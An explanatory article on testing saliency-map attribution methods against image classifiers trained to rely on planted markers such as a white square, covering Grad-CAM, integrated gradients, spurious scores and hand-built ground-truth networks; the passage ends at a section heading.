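# Testing saliency maps on a network known to cheat: what counts as success and failure

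## What a saliency map claims, and a small test of the claim

A saliency map assigns each pixel of an image a number for its importance to a neural network's output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image, with brighter areas where the numbers are higher. An attribution method computes the map from a network, an image and a chosen output class. People use these maps because nobody can read a network directly. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, but there may be millions of them and individual weights have no obvious meaning. Such a network can classify nearly every test image correctly for a bad reason. If a hospital's scanner stamps a letter on the X-rays of its sickest patients, a network may learn to detect the letter instead of the disease, and its accuracy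 at that hospital will still look excellent.

Anyone who offers a saliency map as an explanation claims to know which pixels the network used, and therefore whether its output was based on a bad reason. One way to test this claim is to train a cheating network, meaning one whose behaviour confirms that it relies on a planted marker. The experimenter adds a marker, such as a white square, to the training images of one class, confirms that the trained network relies on it, and then checks whether the saliency maps highlight it. The control is an honest network, which has the same architecture but whose behaviour does not depend on the marker.

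### Cats, automobiles and a white square

In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes with Python code, Birchfield (2026) ran a very small version of this test. Birchfield states in the preface that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, distilled the text from course notes that were also AI-written, and the lecture notes have not been peer-reviewed. The exercise is worth following because it includes nearly every part of the test and the numbers are simple, but it is weak evidence about which method is better.

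Birchfield trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 images of each class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, producing one feature map per filter. This network has two such layers, separated by a pooling step that halves the resolution. After the second layer, it keeps only the highest response in each of sixteen feature maps, regardless of its position, and combines them in a weighted sum. This single score decides between cat and automobile. The network classified 86.5% of the test images correctly.

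Birchfield then trained a second network on the same photographs, but added a white 5×5-pixel square to the top-left corner of every automobile image and not to any cat image. Birchfield then tested both networks on unmarked images and, separately, on marked ones.

| Network | Accuracy on unmarked images | Accuracy on marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original (honest) | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Shortcut (cheating) | 63.0% | 98.0% |

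The square barely affects the original network. The shortcut network is much more accurate than the original when the square is present, but its accuracy drops 35 points, from 98.0% to 63.0%, when the square is absent. The 98.0% makes sense only if the square appeared on automobiles alone in the marked test, as it had in training, because a square on a cat would have produced a wrong answer. A network that relied only on the square would classify every unmarked image as a cat and score 50% on an even mix of the two classes. At 63.0%, the shortcut network probably retains a slight ability to recognise automobiles.

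### Two maps, step by step

Birchfield computed two kinds of map for these networks. The older kind is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced by way of a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score of class $c$ were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values in the image $I$:

$$S_c(I) = w^T I + b$$

The size of each weight would then be the importance of its pixel. A real network is no weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

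$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that carries derivatives from the output back through the layers during training, delivers all of them in one pass. A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative of the three as the pixel's number:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| w_{ij,k} \right|$$

When the shortcut network is given an image of a marked automobile, a high value in the corner of the saliency map means that slightly changing those pixels would change the score a lot. This is a narrower claim than "the network used these pixels". In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out that gradients describe how the score changes when the image changes slightly, not what produced the score.

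The derivative of a network's output with respect to an input can be zero even when that input has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the input has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the derivative is zero, so the input gets no importance. A saliency map could miss a white square in the same way if the network's score stopped rising once the corner was bright enough.

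Grad-CAM, the second kind of map, comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The backward pass stops early here, at the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $A_p^k$ for its value in cell $p$, and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. The first step is to find the derivative of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and to average over the $Z$ cells of each map. That gives one weight per feature map:

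$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}$$

The second step adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets every negative value to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14×14 cells for the networks Selvaraju and colleagues had in mind, which is then stretched to the size of the image. They set negative values to zero because they wanted only the evidence for the class. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

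In Birchfield's network the formula simplifies because the score depends on each feature map only through its highest cell. The derivative therefore equals the final layer's weight $w_k$ at that cell and zero elsewhere, and the average is $w_k/Z$. The Grad-CAM map is the sum of the sixteen feature maps, each weighted in proportion to its $w_k$, with negative values set to zero. If a filter responds strongly to a white square in a corner and has a large positive final weight for "automobile", the map will tend to be bright there.

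Birchfield scored each map by the position of its brightest pixel. The square covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels, so a randomly chosen pixel would fall inside it about 2.4% of the time.

| Network | Test images | Input gradient, peak in the corner | Grad-CAM, peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (honest) | marked | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortcut (cheating) | marked | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Shortcut (cheating) | unmarked | 56.0% | 92.0% |

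On marked images, both methods separate the two networks almost perfectly. The zeros in the first row matter as much as the high numbers below them, because the honest network received the same white squares, so a method that highlighted any bright corner would have failed there. The chapter doesn't give the number of images, but all the percentages are multiples of 4, which would fit a sample of 25. In that case, the gap between 96% and 100% is one image. The test also used only one network of each kind.

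The last row is harder to interpret. Birchfield counts Grad-CAM's 92% in its favour, arguing that averaging over a whole feature map smooths out single-pixel noise and that the network relies on the corner whether or not the square is there. That may be right, since for this network an empty corner is evidence of a cat. But a completely blank map might also count as a hit, because common software reports the first pixel, at the top left, as the peak when all values are equal.

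### Other ways to assign importance

Occlusion needs no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one portion of the image after another and recorded how the classifier's output changed. A portion is important if covering it lowers the score a lot. The network has to run again for every position of the patch, and the patch itself can distort the result. For example, a white patch might add new markers to Birchfield's automobiles as it moves across them.

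Integrated gradients are the answer of Sundararajan and colleagues to the flat stretch in their example. One picks a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, moves in a straight line from it to the actual image $x$, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The pixels' numbers then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. In the one-input example, the method assigns the input the full 1 because the path crosses the stretch where the output was still rising. The integral is multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, a black marker would be invisible on the map, however much the network relied on it.

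*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes one rule of the ordinary backward pass. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a value passes back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active on the forward pass and the value itself is positive. The resulting maps are crisp and detailed, but nearly identical for different classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got almost the same map for the cat as for the dog.

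Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, shares the score out backwards, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides the relevance $R_j$ it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed ($z_{ij}$ for unit $i$):

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The pixel values that LRP produces add up to the score itself. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with the same output for every input can get different LRP maps, because the maps depend on how each network is wired.

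A gradient measures the effect of a small change to the input, occlusion measures the effect of removing part of it, and integrated gradients and LRP divide a total among the pixels. Because these are different quantities, two methods can disagree about an image even when both are computed correctly.

### No answer key for an ordinary network

Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example of such a disagreement. The network is VGG-16, which distinguishes 1,000 classes, and the photograph shows a dog beside a book. The network's top answer was "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The input gradient highlighted the dog and, oddly, some areas around the book. So did SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Molnar says the Grad-CAM map makes no sense, but it would be the correct one if the network had in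 fact relied on something around the book. The same problem arises with a bowl of ramen that the network classified correctly. One map suggests that the network relied on the eggs and chopsticks, another that it relied on the shape of the bowl and some ingredients. The maps themselves don't show which is right, and for an ordinary network nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. A saliency map can be either without the other. For Birchfield's shortcut network and a marked automobile, a map that neatly outlines the car would be plausible but largely unfaithful, while a map that highlights an empty-looking corner would be largely faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg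 think the plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems right for anyone looking for a cheat, because such a map misses the problem and gives people a reason to stop looking.

The obvious checks leave the same gap. One is to alter the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the score falls, but, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, the score may fall simply because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data. Another is to draw a box around the object and count how much of the map lies inside it, but a faithful map will do badly on this check if the network uses the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients picked out some of the leaf. They could think of no empirical test that would separate a fault in the network from a fault in the method, so they argued from axioms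 instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text rather than images, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process and have to judge it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

A planted cheat provides a known answer to check a saliency map against, at least for one part of the image. The shortcut network's two accuracy figures show, without any map, that 25 known pixels account for most of its success. If a map of a marked automobile leaves those pixels dark and highlights the car, the fault lies in the map.

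### The husky and the horse

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe an early and often retold example of this kind of cheating in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained a classifier on twenty photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier.

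The students then saw the same ten images with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and shows which parts of the input matter most. Afterwards, three students trusted the classifier, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a likely feature rose from 12 to 25. This is a large effect for such a small group. But nearly half the students had suspected the snow without any explanation, and the experiment didn't include a sound classifier, so we can't tell how many students would have lost trust in one after seeing LIME's explanations.

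Nobody planted the cheat in the horse case. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type that uses a Fisher vector, a statistical summary of an image's local features. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and its rider, but maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. Samek and Müller (2019) write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the challenge's organisers and participants had overlooked these tags for many years.

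Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifiers by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the deep network's virtually unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer switched from car to horse. These two interventions establish the cheat without relying on LRP. It is less certain how much credit the map deserves, because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that maps highlight watermarks almost regardless of what the network has learned.

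## Building a network that is known to cheat

The horse classifier learned to rely on the source tag by accident, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had to edit images to establish that it did. Anyone testing an attribution method wants to know beforehand that the network cheats. To plant a cheat, the experimenter chooses a marker, decides how often it appears with each class, and trains a network on the edited images. The experimenter then adds the marker to new images, or removes it, and checks whether the network's predictions change accordingly. A saliency map can't replace this check, because the method that produces the map is what's being tested. Security researchers plant marks in much the same way and call them backdoor triggers.

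That step is needed even when the marker goes with the class in every training image. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two classes with one image each. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then made two versions of each image, one with only the central shape and one with only the edge shape. The network got every edge shape right but scored 50% on the central shapes, which is chance. It had ignored the planted central shapes, so a saliency map that left the centre dark would have been correct. Two images are not a typical training set, but this example is enough to show that perfect accuracy doesn't prove a network relies on a particular planted feature.

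Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar problem in a published test. The test's designers had paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that predicted the animal perfectly, and concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images and found that it reached high accuracy with either the background or the animal alone. The network had learned to use both, so a map highlighting the dog could not be counted as wrong.

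### Choosing the marker

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built cheating networks for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. Their three markers were a small text tag with a hospital's initials, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They paired each marker with only one class, such as the tag with the pre-puberty class in the bone-age task.

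The tag occupies a small, definite place in the image, whereas the blur covers everything except the object. This difference greatly affected how well the maps matched the marker. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from four attribution methods with a mask of the marker, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Average similarity across methods and tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur, although the networks relied on both markers. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since a mostly dark map already resembles a mask that is dark except for a small tag. The blur figures also need some caution, because another table in the same paper gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, under a label that the paper doesn't define.

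A marker can cover even more of the image than a blurred background does. If every image of one class had a faint yellow tint, every pixel would carry the marker. The correct map would then be bright everywhere, and nobody would realize from it that the network was relying on the tint.

An opaque marker, such as Birchfield's white square, replaces the pixels under it, so a map that highlights that spot is highlighting the marker. A translucent watermark shares its pixels with the photograph, so a bright spot on the map could mark either one. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added the marker's pixel values to those of the image and capped the sums at the maximum. The marker's visibility then depends on the image, so a white square added to a white sky is invisible. Zhou and colleagues varied visibility on purpose, for instance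 by setting watermark text in sizes from 7 to 15 pixels. They argue that people need attribution methods most for the less visible artefacts. That seems right, since anyone looking through the training images would notice a large white square without a map.

The marker can also stay in one place or move. Zhou and colleagues put their watermark at a random position inside a rectangle. Yang and colleagues randomly shifted whole images when training their CIFAR-10 networks, which moved the marker too, and the networks still learned it. A moving marker makes the test of the maps stricter. If the marker is always in the top left corner, a method that tends to brighten corners will appear to succeed regardless of what the network relies on.

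### How many images to mark

Suppose that there are two classes of equal size, and that the marker appears on a share $s$ of the automobiles and on none of the cats. A marked image is then certainly an automobile, however small $s$ is. What changes with $s$ is the meaning of an unmarked image:

$$P(\text{automobile} \mid \text{no marker}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If every automobile has the marker, an unmarked image must be a cat. If only half of them have it, an unmarked image is an automobile one time in three. A network that relied on the marker alone would be right on $(1+s)/2$ of the images, where $s$ is the share of automobiles with the marker. That is 100% when all of them are marked and 75% when half are. When only some are marked, training can therefore improve accuracy further by making the network learn the object as well. Partial marking is also closer to the accidental cheats in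 real datasets, such as the horse pictures, only some of which had the tag. But it makes it harder to tell what the network relies on in any one image.

A network can learn a marker from very few examples. Yang and colleagues added patterns to between one and several thousand training images of a single class, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, datasets with at least 50,000 training images each. With their strongest pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, three marked images were enough for a significant effect in all six combinations of dataset and class that they report. Patterns spread over many pixels generally had a larger effect than small squares, so the markers that are easiest to show on a map may not be the ones that networks learn most readily.

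However, this effect is weaker than cheating. Three marked images can measurably change a network's output without making it classify images by the marker. Yang and colleagues counted a test image as affected if adding the pattern raised the probability of the marked class by more than one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. An image whose probability for "airplane" rose from 5% to 20% would count, although the network might still confidently classify it as a frog.

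### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call the spurious score. Take unmarked images that the network does not assign to the marker's class. Paste the marker into each of them and run the network again. The score is the share that move to the marker's class:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with marker}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network assigns to image $x$, and $j$ is the class paired with the marker in training. Images the network already assigns to class $j$ are left out because they can't move to it.

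Suppose the network assigns 40 of 200 unmarked hand X-rays to the pre-puberty class. If 144 of the other 160 switch to pre-puberty when the experimenter pastes in the hospital tag, the score is 144/160, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a network spurious, which here means cheating, if its score is above 0.85 for any of their markers, so this network qualifies.

If only 8 of the 160 images switch, the score is 0.05, but that alone doesn't qualify the network as honest. Adebayo and colleagues require a score below 0.1 for each of the three markers in every class, which makes fifteen scores for five bone-age classes. The requirement makes sense because a network could ignore the tag and still treat blurred backgrounds as a sign of late puberty. The cut-off isn't zero, presumably because pasting anything onto an image will change a few borderline answers.

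If 64 of the 160 switch, the score is 0.40 and the network falls between cheating and honest. It may use the marker only when the bones are hard to read, or give it some weight in every image but not enough to determine the prediction. A map that highlights the marker faintly might be exactly right for such a network or much too weak, and the score isn't enough to tell which. It is sensible to leave this network out of a test with a yes-or-no answer. Networks in this range are useful in a different design, which compares a series of networks that cheat to different degrees.

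The cut-offs are conventions. Adebayo and colleagues don't derive 0.85 from anything, and a network just above it still doesn't follow the marker in nearly 15% of the images. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points, so their averages depend less on any single training run.

Birchfield's published figures cover roughly half of this test. If cats and automobiles were equally common and only automobiles received the square, the cats were identical in the marked and unmarked tests, so the whole 35-point difference comes from automobiles. Their accuracy must have risen by 70 points, from between 26% and 30% to at least 96%. So at least 94% of the automobiles that the shortcut network had missed were classified correctly when the square was added. But most of the images that count towards a spurious score would be cats, and Birchfield doesn't report how the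 network classified cats with the square. It might have needed both the square and a slight resemblance to a car to classify an image as an automobile.

A high score shows that the marker can override the object, but the network may still be able to recognise the object. Yang and colleagues found that training with a few marked images barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images, but accuracy dropped significantly when they added the pattern to the test images. Experimenters should therefore also report accuracy on unmarked images, as Birchfield did.

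### An accuracy that only the marker can explain

Zhou and colleagues found a way to prove from accuracy alone that a network relies on the marker, by making the object in each photograph useless for predicting the label. With photographs of cats and dogs, for example, the experimenter discards the true labels and gives each photograph a new label, A or B, by flipping a coin. The experimenter then adds the marker to 90% of the images labelled A and 10% of those labelled B, so that the marker's presence or absence correctly predicts the label 90% of the time.

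A coin flip decided each new label, so the fur, ears and background in the photograph carry no information about it. A network could memorise the labels of its training images, but that won't help it with new ones. On new images, a network that ignores the marker has an expected accuracy of 50%. If the network reaches 90% on them, it must be using the marker.

The same reasoning shows how often a network follows the marker. Let $q$ be the share of new images on which the network's answer matches the marker, meaning A when it is present and B when it is absent. When the answer matches, it is correct 90% of the time. When it doesn't, it is correct 10% of the time. The accuracy is therefore

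$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8\,q$$

An accuracy of 90% requires $q = 1$, so the network follows the marker on every image. At 70%, it follows the marker on three images out of four. At 50%, $q$ is one half, which is how often a network that ignored the marker would match it by chance.

Zhou and colleagues state the rule more generally. If each image keeps its true label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one, a network that ignores the marker has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. The coin flip is the case $r = 0.5$. With $r = 0.8$ the ceiling is 80%, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the marker.

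The ceiling applies to expected accuracy, so a network can still beat it by luck on a small test. With 100 new images and a ceiling of 50%, the binomial distribution gives a network that ignores the marker about a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more right. Someone who trains forty such networks and keeps the best one should expect a score like that. The chance of getting 90 or more right is below one in $10^{16}$, so luck is not a realistic explanation for a score that high.

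The proof holds only if adding the marker changes nothing else in the image, and this condition is easy to break. If the editing program also compresses the marked files more heavily, a network could detect the compression across the whole image instead of relying on the marker. The proof also doesn't show which part of the marker the network uses, so a network that learned to detect a text tag may be using only one letter.

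This certainty requires an odd training task. With coin-flip labels, learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't help the network, so it has no knowledge of the object to compete with the marker. Networks that cheat by accident have usually learned something about the object too. Raising $r$ makes the object useful again, but then high accuracy proves only that the network uses the marker somewhere. Even with coin-flip labels, networks don't always learn the cheat. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on relabelled bird photographs and analysed only the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy.

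### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their two-image example that no training procedure guarantees which information a network will use, so they set the weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with several coloured patches on a plain background and outputs the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about the size of a small trained network, but every step of its computation is known.

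Zhang and colleagues first combine ReLU operations into a unit that reports whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

For $i = 4$, the output is 0 when $x$ is 4 or less and 1 when $x$ is 5 or more. Subtracting the output for $i = 5$ leaves a detector that gives 1 for the number 5 and 0 for every other whole number. A colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so three detectors identify it:

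$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

The result is 1 only if all three match. Convolutional layers then add up the matches for each colour, and the colour with the largest total determines the output. Every pixel of that colour counts equally towards the output, and every pixel of the other patch colours counts against it, so the correct map is known, including the sign of each pixel.

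Zhang and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is how strongly the map marks those pixels on average. A method passed if its F1 was at least 0.5. That threshold is arbitrary, but some of the failures are informative.

Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a grey that most people would take for black (20 out of 255 in each channel). Occlusion also depended on filling the covered area with the right colour. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, which is meant to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues counted only evidence for the class and blurred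 the correct answer to match its coarse maps.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to measure how much unfamiliar images reduce the accuracy of tests that alter pixels, a weakness Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out. They could switch this problem off by having the network ignore unfamiliar colours, or on by having those colours activate extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network, which makes the output unpredictable. They then ranked the attribution methods by each of three alteration tests and measured how well each ranking correlated with the one based on the known answer. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

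| Alteration test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disturb the output |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (add the highest-ranked pixels step by step) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove them step by step) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (alter random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the disturbance on, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. Even without it, the agreement was far from perfect. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength and form of the disturbance themselves, so these results don't show how badly the tests perform on trained networks.

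The same doubt applies to everything measured on this network. It counts colours, so there is no object to recognise and no marker to cheat with. The response of its colour detectors peaks sharply at one exact value, where the derivative is undefined. This could help or hurt gradient methods in a way that no trained network would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They treat the exercise as a sanity check, in which one failure refutes the claim that a method works for every network of this kind, but a pass proves little.

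### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Another option is to set some of a network's weights by hand and train the rest. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) fixed only the weights needed to prevent part of the image from affecting the network's output. They also presented the work as an extended abstract at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

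Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG-16 and removed its last pooling step, so that the convolutional layers end in 256 feature maps of 14×14 cells, which feed into the layers that decide the class. They permanently set every connection from the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cells in the upper rows still respond to some pixels further down, because the convolutions overlap. Tracing these overlaps back to the image shows that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the area, cannot affect the output.

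The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blind area. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have the object near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. Each image in the first set is two photographs joined at the boundary, and each image in the second is a picture of one animal stacked on another, made by an image generator. For each map, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the values in the blind area by the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0.

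| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| XGradCAM | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| AblationCAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 0.49, so these figures are not shares of the map's brightness. Grad-CAM scores well below that, but it still highlights an animal that cannot affect the network's output. EigenCAM does worse than the uniform map.

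The cause is Grad-CAM's averaging step. In this network the derivatives are zero in the bottom nine rows, but their average over a whole feature map usually isn't. Grad-CAM then multiplies the entire feature map, including the rows that the network ignores, by that average. If a filter responds to fur, and fur in the visible part of the picture counts towards the class, Grad-CAM will also highlight fur in the part that the network ignores.

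Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simpler network with random weights, one convolutional layer, and no access to the lower half of its feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. This result is weaker evidence than the trained network, because the random weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. In about half of all such networks, the sum at a given cell is therefore below zero and Grad-CAM shows nothing there.

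HiResCAM avoids the error by multiplying each cell by its own derivative instead of an average, and it gets a perfect score. But its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network is blind to only the bottom 24%. The strip in between can affect the output, because cells higher up respond to it, but HiResCAM never highlights it. A test that only checks whether the blind area is dark can't detect this fault, and an all-black map would also pass.

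The blind network establishes with certainty where a map must be dark, but not where it should be bright. It still has a large advantage over the colour counter. Defenders of integrated gradients can object to the colour counter that no real network detects colours by exact matching, or that the baseline was a poor choice. Defenders of Grad-CAM have no such easy reply to the blind network, because it has a standard architecture, was trained on ordinary photographs, and has close to normal accuracy. For a marker, the nearest equivalent is a network trained on real images that passes a behavioural test such as the spurious score. The watermark networks of Clark and colleagues are of this kind. The experimenter does not know exactly what such a network computes, but it could plausibly have learned the same cheat by accident.

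## Deciding beforehand what a correct map would show

A high spurious score proves that a network follows the marker, but the experimenter still has to say which pixels a correct map would highlight. These pixels form the ground-truth mask, which the experimenter should fix before computing any map, because almost any result is easy to defend afterwards. Suppose a map of one of Birchfield's marked automobiles is bright at the wheels and dark in the corner. Someone could argue that the network used the wheels too. If the map is bright along the edges of the square and dark inside it, they could argue that the network detects edges. If the whole map glows faintly, they could argue that the network searched everywhere for a square. Each explanation may be true of some network, but if the experimenter accepts whichever one fits the map, no method can fail the test.

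### Why a radiologist's outline won't do

A mask that already exists is convenient but may be the wrong standard for a correct map. In medical imaging, radiologists have often outlined the disease, and researchers have scored maps by how well they match those outlines. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) used boxes drawn around pneumonia on chest X-rays and called them ground truth.

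Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They trained networks to recognise ten findings on chest X-rays and computed maps with seven attribution methods. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A second group of radiologists outlined the same findings independently, which showed how closely people agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. Its brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often, on average, than the point the second group picked. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the results as a warning about the maps.

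That warning is fair for a doctor who wants a map to show where the disease is, but the maps may still have represented the networks accurately. The network was very good at detecting "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, which were one of the ten findings. It scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the outline in only 35.7% of cases. A network might recognise a pacemaker from a short piece of wire, or from something else that patients with pacemakers have in common. A faithful map would then miss most of the outline. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. They also found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, which would make sense if some of the mismatch came from the network.

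This kind of scoring misleads anyone looking for a cheat, because a faithful map of a network that relies only on the hospital's tag scores zero. Papers still use it. *MedicalPatchNet* reports how often a map's brightest point falls inside an expert's outline, and *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the lungs.

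### How much of the marker

With a planted marker, the experimenter knows which pixels changed, but a network that relies on a white square may use only part of it. Suppose a saliency map of a marked automobile highlights only five of the square's 25 pixels. Its brightest pixel and all of its saliency are in the square, but it covers only 20% of the square. The map would fail a test that required it to cover the whole marker, even though the network may have used only those five pixels.

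Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the share of the map's total that falls inside the mask. If $s_i$ is the number that the map gives pixel $i$, and the image has $D$ pixels, the share for a set of pixels $F$ is

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

They set two conditions for a correct map. If $F$ contains every feature the network uses, the share should be close to 1. If $F$ contains only features that carry no information about the label, such as a white border added to randomly chosen images, the share should fall towards 0 as the network becomes more accurate. Neither condition specifies how the importance should be divided within the marker.

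The experimenter must also decide how far the mask extends past the cue. A filter that detects the border of a white square responds to the contrast between the square and its surroundings, so pixels outside the square also affect its output. A one-pixel margin enlarges the mask for Birchfield's square from 25 pixels to 36. Grad-CAM needs a much wider margin, because each cell of a 14×14 grid covers 16×16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. These margins are reasonable as long as nobody widens the mask after seeing where the map is bright.

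### Which class to explain

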